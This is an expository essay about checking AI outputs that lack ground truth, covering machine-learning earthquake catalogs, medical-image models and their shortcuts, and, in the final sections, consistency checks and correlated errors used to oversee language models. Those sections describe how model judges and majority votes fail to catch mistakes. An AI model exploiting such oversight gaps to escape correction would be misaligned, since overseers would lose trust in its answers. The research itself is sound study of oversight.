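Van den Ende and Ampuero (2020), in *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California*, replied that the comparison was too lenient. Earthquakes cluster even when no large one is coming, so a 20-day count can often exceed a steady background rate. When they used a model that reproduces the many short gaps between real earthquakes, only 15 of the same 46 mainshocks (33%) had unusually high activity beforehand. By this stricter standard, activity was unusually high 16% of the time in the year before the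 mainshocks, so about half of the 15 cases could be coincidences. After allowing for such fluctuations, they found that background activity could not explain 18% of the sequences they analysed.

Both sides used the same detections, so their disagreement was about what counts as normal activity. Azad Khan and colleagues tested the effects of the catalog and the definition separately, using 74 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or above. The table gives the share of these mainshocks that had foreshocks when the team included events of all magnitudes.

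| What counts as foreshocks | Routine catalog | Strict machine catalog | Full machine catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| More events than a steady background would produce | 46% | 58% | 61% |
| More than a model of past gaps between events would produce | 22% | 27% | 30% |
| More than in 99% of 20-day periods over most of the previous year | 23% | 26% | 28% |
| Any event of magnitude 3 or above | 35% | 35% | 35% |

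Using the strict catalog instead of the full one changes each figure by at most 3 percentage points, or about two mainshocks. Changing the definition of foreshocks can lower the figure in the full catalog from 61% to 28%. Trugman and Ross's conclusion would therefore have passed a test that only removed uncertain detections, even though it depends heavily on how they defined foreshocks.

Azad Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the year before the mainshocks would have been spent under an alarm if each burst of activity that met a definition started a 20-day alarm. The result was 31% for the steady-background definition and 3% for the definition based on past 20-day periods. They prefer the second definition, applied to the strict catalog with poorly covered magnitudes removed. With that choice, 20 of the 74 mainshocks (27%) had foreshocks.

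Their study also shows why the machine catalog added so little. It is far more complete overall than the routine catalog, but the improvement is very uneven. Near 72% of the mainshocks, the two catalogs' completeness differed by no more than 0.25 magnitude units. Even among the 21 mainshocks where completeness improved by more than that, the number with foreshocks rose only from 6 to 7.

### Removing small earthquakes step by step

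Researchers can also raise the minimum magnitude gradually and see where a result changes. *Does Foreshock Identification Depend on Seismic Monitoring Capability?* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 32 California mainshocks of magnitude 5 or above, raising the minimum from 1.5 to 3.0.

When they counted any earthquake within 20 days and 10 kilometres as a foreshock, the share of mainshocks with foreshocks fell from 80–90% to about 40%. Chance can produce a large drop of this kind. If an area averages 0.05 unrelated earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above in 20 days, the chance of at least one in that time is about 5%. If b is 1, earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or above are about 32 times as common, and the chance of at least one rises to 79%.

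Two other methods were much more stable. One grouped earthquakes by magnitude and by how close they were in time and space, and found foreshocks before about 40% of the mainshocks at every threshold. The other compared each 20-day count with earlier ones and found foreshocks before 20–30%. But a stable method can still be inaccurate. In simulated catalogs where about half of the mainshocks had foreshocks, the clustering method was right 82% of the time and the comparison with earlier counts only 65%.

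Cui and colleagues also used the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. It gives the expected rate at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ Ke^(α(Mᵢ − Mc)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

Here μ is the background rate, Mc is the minimum magnitude, and the sum covers every earlier earthquake i, with magnitude Mᵢ and time tᵢ. Each earthquake adds aftershocks that become less frequent according to the Omori-Utsu law, and larger earthquakes add more. If activity before a mainshock is much higher than the model predicts, something else may be driving it, such as slow fault movement that produces no shaking.

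With a minimum magnitude of 1.5, activity was unusually high by this standard in 8 of 14 foreshock sequences. At higher minimums, activity in several of the 8 was no longer unusually high. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the loss of small earthquakes, which the model needs to estimate how one earthquake triggers another. In this case, failing the stricter test does not show that the original result was wrong.

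*New Physical Implications From Revisiting Foreshock Activity in Southern California* (Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi, 2023) used different statistical methods and also found foreshock sequences that ETAS could not explain.

### Triggered earthquakes that may be coincidences

A conclusion can be false even if every detection behind it is real. *False Positives in the Identification of Dynamic Earthquake Triggering* (Hardebeck, DeSalvio and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a result from the Southern California machine catalog. DeSalvio and Fan, who both took part in the new study, had earlier searched 185 areas along the region's faults. They reported in 2023 that 70% of 1,388 large earthquakes around the world were followed within a day by a significant increase in earthquakes in at least one of these areas.

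To measure how often coincidence would give the same result, Hardebeck and colleagues created catalogs with no true link between the distant and local earthquakes. Some were simulations. For most of the others, they left the local earthquakes unchanged and shifted the times of the distant ones by a week to a year. They then ran the original statistical tests on each area, using periods of 2, 6, 12 and 24 hours after each distant earthquake.

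In simulations where earthquakes happened independently, about 1.5–2.5% of tests gave a false positive. With realistic aftershocks, the rate was about 5–8%, and with shifted times it was 3.5–8.5%. These rates are reasonable for tests at 95% confidence, but the original study ran a very large number of tests.

With 185 areas and four periods, there were 740 possible tests for each distant earthquake. On average, about 47 had enough local earthquakes to analyse. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

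1 − 0.95⁴⁷ ≈ 91%

The actual figure should be lower, because the areas and periods overlap. In the shifted data, about 70% of distant earthquakes still appeared to trigger local ones, the same share as in the original study. The false positives were also spread similarly across areas and periods. Coincidence could therefore explain almost all of the result, although Hardebeck and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the triggering was real.

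The 2010 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake was the clear exception. It was followed by increases in about 30 areas, compared with at most about 15 for any distant earthquake in the shifted data. This supports the claim that it triggered earthquakes across much of Southern California, but does not independently confirm the 275-kilometre limit, because both studies used the same machine catalog.

The 2023 study's own null tests gave lower false positive rates. The study simulated Southern California as a single area, where bursts in different places partly average out, but its main analysis treated each of the 185 areas separately. It also shifted the times for only eight areas. A null test needs to divide the data the same way as the analysis it checks.

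Larger catalogs can make this problem worse because more areas will have enough earthquakes to test. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of usable tests from 47 to 94 would raise the chance of at least one false positive from 91% to 99%.

### Forecasting as a test

If the additional detections contain useful information about earthquakes, they should help forecast later ones. A researcher can make one forecast from the routine catalog and another from the machine catalog, then compare both with later earthquakes so large that nobody doubts they happened. The researcher then doesn't have to decide whether each small detection is real.

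Beroza, Segou and Mousavi (2021), in *Machine learning and earthquake forecasting*, expected the small earthquakes in the new catalogs to show which faults were becoming active and how stress was changing in fine detail. Models that calculate these stress changes were already beginning to outperform purely statistical ones. But Beroza and colleagues acknowledged that the value of the extra information was unclear and doubted that the usual methods would make full use of it.

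A test on the 2016–17 earthquakes in central Italy justified their doubts. Mancini, Segou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Use of High-Resolution and Deep-Learning Seismic Catalogs*, gave established forecasting models three enhanced catalogs, each complete down to magnitudes at least two units lower than the real-time catalog, but the forecasts improved little.

The added events could still be real. Mancini and colleagues found that the usual 2-kilometre forecasting grid was too coarse to capture very local triggering. If a small earthquake mainly affects the area within 300 metres, spreading the forecast over a whole grid square dilutes it by a factor of about 14.

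Differences in magnitudes and locations between catalogs also affected the scores. If one catalog's magnitudes are 0.2 units higher than another's and b is 1, the first catalog will contain 58% more earthquakes above any given magnitude. A forecast can then look better or worse depending on which catalog is used to score it.

How much small earthquakes improve a forecast also depends on the model. *Forecasting the 2016-2017 Central Apennines Earthquake Sequence with a Neural Point Process* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2023) tested a neural network on the same Italian sequence. Including small earthquakes improved the network's forecasts more than those of ETAS, the standard model, so at least some of the small events contained information that ETAS had not used.

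More recently, Dervisi, Segou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a deep learning approach for short-term data-driven spatiotemporal seismicity rate forecasting*, are developing neural networks to forecast earthquake rates. In a related conference presentation, Dervisi, Segou and Baptie (2025) reported that two kinds of network forecast about equally well. They consider the approach promising if the training data accurately reflect how real sequences behave. A network trained on a catalog with many false or missing aftershocks could learn the wrong pattern.

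Better forecasts would not prove that the extra detections were separate earthquakes. If an associator often splits one aftershock into two, the duplicates will be most common where real activity is highest, and a model could use them to forecast more activity there. A researcher could test for this by removing likely duplicates and rerunning the forecasts.

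## Checking AI readings of medical images that no doctor can make

For some medical images, researchers can check each of a model's answers even though no doctor could have given them, because the correct answer is recorded elsewhere or emerges later. An eye doctor cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but the patient's file records it. A radiologist may see nothing wrong in a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), but a cancer that was already there may be found a year or two later. Earthquakes too faint for an expert to see are harder to check because they usually leave no other record.

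### Answers already on file

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from an American eye-screening service. The networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The networks also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average in UK Biobank, where guessing the average age for everyone would be off by 7.1 years.

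Predicting heart attacks and similar events over the next five years was harder. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator. UK Biobank's volunteers were fairly healthy, so the test included only 150 events, and the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.65 to 0.74. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66, so a network that can estimate age from the retina could score close to that without detecting any other sign of heart risk.

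Later work gives somewhat better evidence that the photographs contain information beyond the patient's age. *Replacing the Framingham-based equation for prediction of cardiovascular disease risk* (2022) reports a system that was up to 12% more accurate than a score based on the Framingham equations, which already include age and sex. The gain was largest for the people at highest risk. The system used each patient's age, sex and ethnicity as well as the photographs.

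*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), better known from its 2022 journal version (Gichoya et al.), reports that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. In three large collections, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. A model built to diagnose disease could use race and make more mistakes on Black patients, and radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to notice.

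### Finding out what a model relied on

Scoring the model's answers does not show how it reached them. Banerjee and colleagues tried to find what in the X-rays let the model predict race. They removed information from the images and tested how well other facts about the patients predicted race without any image.

| Information given to the model | Retrained on altered images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
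| Image shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | above 0.95 |
| Image with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | Yes | 0.94–0.96 |
| Image with one ninth blanked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 |
| One ninth of the image only | Yes | 0.60–0.88 |
| Image with random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred image | No | 0.64–0.72 |
| Body mass index, no image | – | 0.55 |
| Disease labels, no image | – | 0.52–0.61 |

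They also filtered the images. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks retrained on high-pass images still scored well even when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays.

The middle column of the table affects how to read the scores. A network may do worse on blurred images because blurring removed the information it needs, or because it was not trained on blurred images. Retraining it on them distinguishes these explanations, since the retrained network can do well only if the information is still there. But retraining produces a new network, which may use different information in the image from the original.

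Blanking out part of an image tests whether the AI relies on a local clue, such as the letters that hospital staff place in a corner of an X-ray. Blanking out any single ninth of the image made little difference, so the AI did not depend on one corner. It could still have relied on a clue that appears in several places, because blanking out one of them would leave the others.

Researchers also use attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. Poplin and colleagues showed such maps to eye doctors without telling them what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the maps for age highlighted blood vessels. However, the maps came from smaller, weaker networks, and the networks that produced the main results may have used other features. In the race study, the maps didn't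 consistently highlight any region.

### Right answers from shortcuts

A shortcut is a clue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the condition the model should detect. An example is the fixed arrival position that could inflate EQTransformer's score on one earthquake dataset.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well a model could score on pneumonia just by recognizing where an X-ray came from. They used X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, gives a high AUC for pneumonia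 of 0.861.

A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data to make pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other. This raised the score on X-rays from the two sources, but not on those from Indiana.

Data from another hospital are therefore a much better test than held-back data from the same one. When Banerjee and colleagues trained the race networks on one hospital's X-rays and tested them on another's, the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96 to 0.98. They concluded that scanner settings and staff habits alone could not explain the result.

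This test can't detect a habit that the hospitals share. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) later found that technical settings affect the networks' predictions of race, partly because of biases in how the original images were collected. So some of the signal probably comes from how staff take and process X-rays.

Showing that a model uses a clue is also harder than showing that it could. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its final layer, and trained only the new layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86, so the network's internal features contained information about race, but its diagnoses may or may not depend on that information. A more direct test, possible with hospital records, is to compare how often the model misses disease in Black and white patients.

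### Waiting for the outcome

A tumour that barely shows on a mammogram may grow until anyone can see it, so a later diagnosis can provide the ground truth for an earlier image. The most useful cases are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined 119 mammograms taken before such diagnoses and saw nothing abnormal in 82 of them (69%), even in hindsight.

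A model's score depends heavily on whether the test includes interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 3% of Norwegian mammograms that one system rated most suspicious. These mammograms included 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening but only 19.0% of the interval cancers, or 67% of the two groups combined. Testing only on cancers that radiologists had found would not show whether the system can detect cancers they missed. The 19.0% is also hard to interpret, because some interval cancers start after the mammogram, and a low score would then have been correct.

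Models can also flag some cancers years early. RSNA's *AI Could Provide ‘Early Alert’ for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) describes a Swedish test of three commercial systems, each set to flag 10% of women who stayed free of cancer. The systems flagged up to 39.3% of cancers two years before diagnosis, up to 25.2% four years before and up to 19.7% six years before. They flagged 12.7% to 17% ten years before diagnosis, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

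Fredrik Strand, a senior author of the study, described the six-year result as about 20% of cancers showing signs already visible to AI. That seems too high, because a system that knew nothing would also flag 10% of the women who later had cancer. Suppose a share s of the cancers show real signs, the system flags all of those, and it flags 10% of the rest by chance. Then

s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.197

and s is about 11%. Most flagged women would also never get cancer in the period. If 60 of 10,000 women were due a diagnosis two years later, the system would flag about 24 of them and 994 others.

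A high score might also reflect a general risk factor, such as dense breast tissue, rather than an early tumour. Researchers can check this by comparing the place the model marked with the site of the later cancer. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, did this for women with cancers found at screening whose two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10%. Four years before diagnosis, one model's marks matched the cancer site in 26 of 43 cases and another's in 27 of 47. In the remaining cases the mark was somewhere else, but a test based only on scores would still count them as successes.

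Of the correctly marked mammograms taken four years before diagnosis, radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared rated 89% as normal or as showing only non-specific signs. The study doesn't report how often marks placed at random would have matched the cancer's location, so the exact strength of the evidence is unclear. But the matches rose to 35 of 43 and 35 of 47 two years before diagnosis, as expected if the models were detecting growing tumours.

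### What the screening trials found

Researchers need a trial to learn what would happen if doctors acted on the model's answers, because looking back at old mammograms can't show this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

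| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did. False positives were about equally common in the two groups.

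Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share found at screening would still have risen to 338/431, or 78%. So most of the increase in that share comes from extra cancers that would not have appeared within two years. Some would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Results from the next screening round should help distinguish these cases, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if the software mainly found them earlier.

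A larger trial could settle the question about interval cancers. England launched one in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If it had two equal groups and the same rates as MASAI, there would be about 540 interval cancers in the group screened with AI and 615 in the group screened without it. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

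In MASAI, a radiologist still had to decide whether to act on a mark, even if nothing was visible there. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used a different scan, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that software scored 59,810 normal mammograms and rated 4,555 women as high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the trial, which randomly assigned them to an offer of MRI or to ordinary screening. According to AuntMinnie, the score combines underlying risk, suspicious signs and the chance that other tissue is hiding a tumour.

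*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, late detection occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Late detection meant an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer in the lymph nodes. If the groups were equal in size, these rates represent only about 17 women without MRI and 3 with it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also need longer follow-up to find out whether MRI reduces deaths.

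### When only some patients are followed up

The rate of late detection among low-risk women was just under 3 per 1,000, which suggests the software's score separates the groups well. But the low-risk women were not part of the randomised trial, and only 29% of the high-risk women joined it. Those who joined may differ from those who didn't.

A model can look much better than it is when the patients it flags get more thorough follow-up than the rest. Suppose 10,000 women have normal mammograms and 40 of them have a hidden cancer. A model flags 500 women, including 20 of the 40. All the flagged women have an MRI scan, which finds all 20 cancers. The other women have only ordinary care, which finds 8 of the remaining 20 within two years. The model seems to have caught 20 of 28 cancers, or 71%, but it caught 20 of 40, or 50%.

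Scanning a random sample of unflagged women would correct this, but it would be expensive because so few of them have cancer. If there were 20 cancers among 9,500 women, a sample of 1,000 would be expected to contain about two. A cheaper method is to weight each known cancer by 1 divided by the follow-up rate in that woman's group, flagged or unflagged. If researchers followed 90% of flagged women and found 90 cancers, and followed 45% of unflagged women and found 45, the weighted total would be 100 in each group, and estimated recall would fall from 67% to 50%. This works only if women with cancer were as likely to be followed up as other women in the same group, which is doubtful when symptoms bring people back to the doctor.

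The opposite bias arises when doctors ignore the model. If the radiologists see nothing, a woman with a high score has no further tests, and a real but slow-growing tumour may be counted as a false alarm. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* makes this error less likely by treating a high-scoring woman as free of cancer only after two more negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up. Women who stop attending drop out of the count, and attendance in Norway is 76%, according to Martiniussen and colleagues.

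Treatment can also change the outcome before anyone records it. Suppose a model flags 100 people, 10 of whom would have a heart attack within five years without treatment, and doctors prevent half of those heart attacks by treating everyone on the list. Only five heart attacks happen, so the model's precision appears to be 5% instead of 10%. Researchers can avoid this by withholding the model's predictions from doctors for a randomly chosen group, but that becomes hard to justify once they believe the predictions are right.

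## Checking AI answers that nobody can mark

When a model flags a woman's mammogram, doctors can eventually learn whether she had cancer. Many answers from general AI systems can never be checked against an outcome, or cannot be checked soon enough to be useful. A forecast for 2050 cannot be checked in time to guide a decision today. A judgement that one research plan is better than another may never be checked, because nobody will carry out both.

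If overseers can't answer a question any better than the system can, they have to rely on the same kinds of evidence as seismologists. They can check whether the system's answers to related questions are consistent, as the arrival times of one earthquake must be. They can also compare its answers with a second system's and ask experts to judge a sample.

### Rules that any correct set of answers must obey

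The probability that an event will happen and the probability that it won't must add up to 100%. If a system gives 70% to "the river will flood this spring" and 50% to "the river will not flood this spring", at least one answer is wrong. An overseer can see this without knowing anything about rivers, but can't tell which answer is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a general method. They look for a rule that the correct answers to related questions must satisfy, then search for questions on which the system's answers break it. Each violation proves that the system made a mistake, even if it is far better than any person. They tested the method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions, using systems that are now several generations old.

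The chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays better than any human, so nobody can reliably mark its rating of a single position. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues tested whether the rating stayed the same after four changes that should not affect it. The table gives the share of positions in which the rating changed by more than a given amount.

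| Change to the position | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 19.1% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Mirror the position, so that White and Black swap places | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

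Large failures were rare but serious. Rotating one board changed White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that reduced it to 0%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find such failures. When Fluri and colleagues let the engine examine four times as many positions, the failures only halved. For this stronger version, changes above 0.5 appeared in 0.01% of random boards, so an overseer who tested 1,000 boards would have about a 10% chance of seeing one. An algorithm that repeatedly altered boards to make the inconsistency worse raised the rate to 0.4%. That rate shows how easily a deliberate search can find failures, but it is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary games.

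For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues questioned two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its denial sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
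| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last row uses a stricter standard than the first two. For a denial or a rewording, a score of 0.2 means the forecasts were off by 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 4 percentage points gives the same score. Fluri and colleagues infer from GPT-4's weak result that complex rules may keep exposing mistakes as models improve. The lack of progress between the two models supports this inference, but the high rate partly reflects the stricter standard.

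A language model can also give different answers to the same question by chance. Fluri and colleagues asked identical questions four times and found that this randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with reworded questions.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, and then to ten altered versions of each with a better or worse criminal record. In about 5% of cases, it denied bail to the original defendant but granted it when the record was worse. A smaller model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. An overseer who can see inside a model can therefore choose the tests that the model is most likely to fail.

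### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters are also accurate, an overseer could rank forecasters without waiting for events to happen. Testing them on past questions also avoids the wait, but a model may have seen the outcomes in training, and some kinds of event have no useful history. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether consistency could serve as a proxy for accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

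They treat forecasts as prices. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 60% to its denial, and will buy a bet on either at that price. A trader could sell it both bets, each worth $1 if it wins, for $1.20 in total. Exactly one bet wins, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are. Paleka and colleagues use a more realistic market in which prices move as people trade. For forecasts p and q of an event and its denial, the profit is then

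V = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, the threshold they chose for a violation. The same measure works for all ten of their rules, so they can add up the results.

They applied it to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that had already resolved. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)². The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for some of the rules. A high value means more inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

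| Rule | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its denial sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency predicted accuracy, but not under every rule. With the simplest rule, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate on one set of questions and less accurate on the other. The rule about conditional probability predicted accuracy much better. However, there were few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues left out those that did worse than always answering 50%. General ability could also explain part of the link, since better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general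 knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. They asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until no trader could make a guaranteed profit from them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate. Greater consistency after such a correction therefore gives an overseer no reason to trust a model's forecasts more.

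### Answers that are consistent and wrong

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the ten rules. It passes the rules on denials and rewording, for example, even though its answers contain no information. It fails the rule on conditional probability, because it gives 50% to "A and B" when the rule requires 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This may be one reason why that rule tracked accuracy better. In chess, an engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all four tests on Leela.

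A forecaster can also pass all ten rules and do worse than the one that always says 50%. Suppose it gives an 80% chance of drought next summer. It gives a 50% chance of a poor harvest if there is a drought and 25% if there isn't. Its other answers follow:

- drought and poor harvest: 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%
- poor harvest: 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 45%
- drought, poor harvest or both: 0.8 + 0.45 − 0.4 = 85%
- no drought: 20%

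No trader could make a guaranteed profit from these forecasts. But suppose the true chance of drought is 20%. The expected Brier score for the drought forecast is then 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8², or 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50%. The harvest forecast is also wrong, at 45% instead of 30%, even though both conditional forecasts behind it are correct. The answers still fit together because the mistake about drought carried over to every related answer. For a similar reason, a relocated cluster of earthquakes can look sharp but be in the wrong place.

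### How often language models make the same mistakes

An overseer who can't mark an answer can ask a different model. Its agreement is more useful if the two models make mistakes independently, as with a second earthquake picker.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the measure corrects for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, much as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between human reviewers.

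Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and each question has one correct and three wrong options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, the measure is (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly favour different options still count as similar.

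Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, agreement between models will become weaker evidence that an answer is right, while people rely on it more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if errors were random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company, or built on the same design, shared more mistakes, but accurate models shared many even when their companies and designs were different.

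Errors in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, two models that answer every question correctly will appear to make the same mistakes. The effect grows with accuracy because errors in the key make up a larger share of a more accurate model's apparent mistakes. Neither result shows how large the effect is.

Shared mistakes affect scores when one model judges another. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right and marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. A weaker model gets 60% right, all of them among the judge's 80%. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the 20% of questions they both get wrong, the judge accepts another 12%, and the weaker model scores 72% instead of 60%. A stronger model that gets 90% right, including all of the judge's 80%, scores too low. The judge rejects the 10% that only the stronger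 model got right and, at the same rate of agreement, accepts 6% that both got wrong, so the stronger model scores 86%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models: judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. This kind of judge is therefore poorly suited to detecting that a system has surpassed it.

Choosing a judge from another company does not remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, though the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

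More recent evidence comes from law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) finds that, on average, 87% of the models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. This is a share of all the models that failed, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for pairs. If 87% of those models chose one wrong option and the rest chose another, two of them picked at random would agree about 77% of the time.

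The benchmark also tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The vote would have done much better if the models' errors had been independent. Fifteen models that are each right 70% of the time would then produce a correct majority on 95% of questions. Voting worked better among the earthquake associators, where it removed most of the events built from unrelated noise.

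The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, since an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 models agreed on a wrong answer.

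### Scoring experts from their answers alone

Some methods try to work out who is right from the pattern of answers, without an answer key. Peer prediction does this by asking each expert to predict what the others will say.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, explain it with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the two radii. The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4. (The puzzle appeared in a 1982 American university entrance exam, and the examiners had the wrong answer.)

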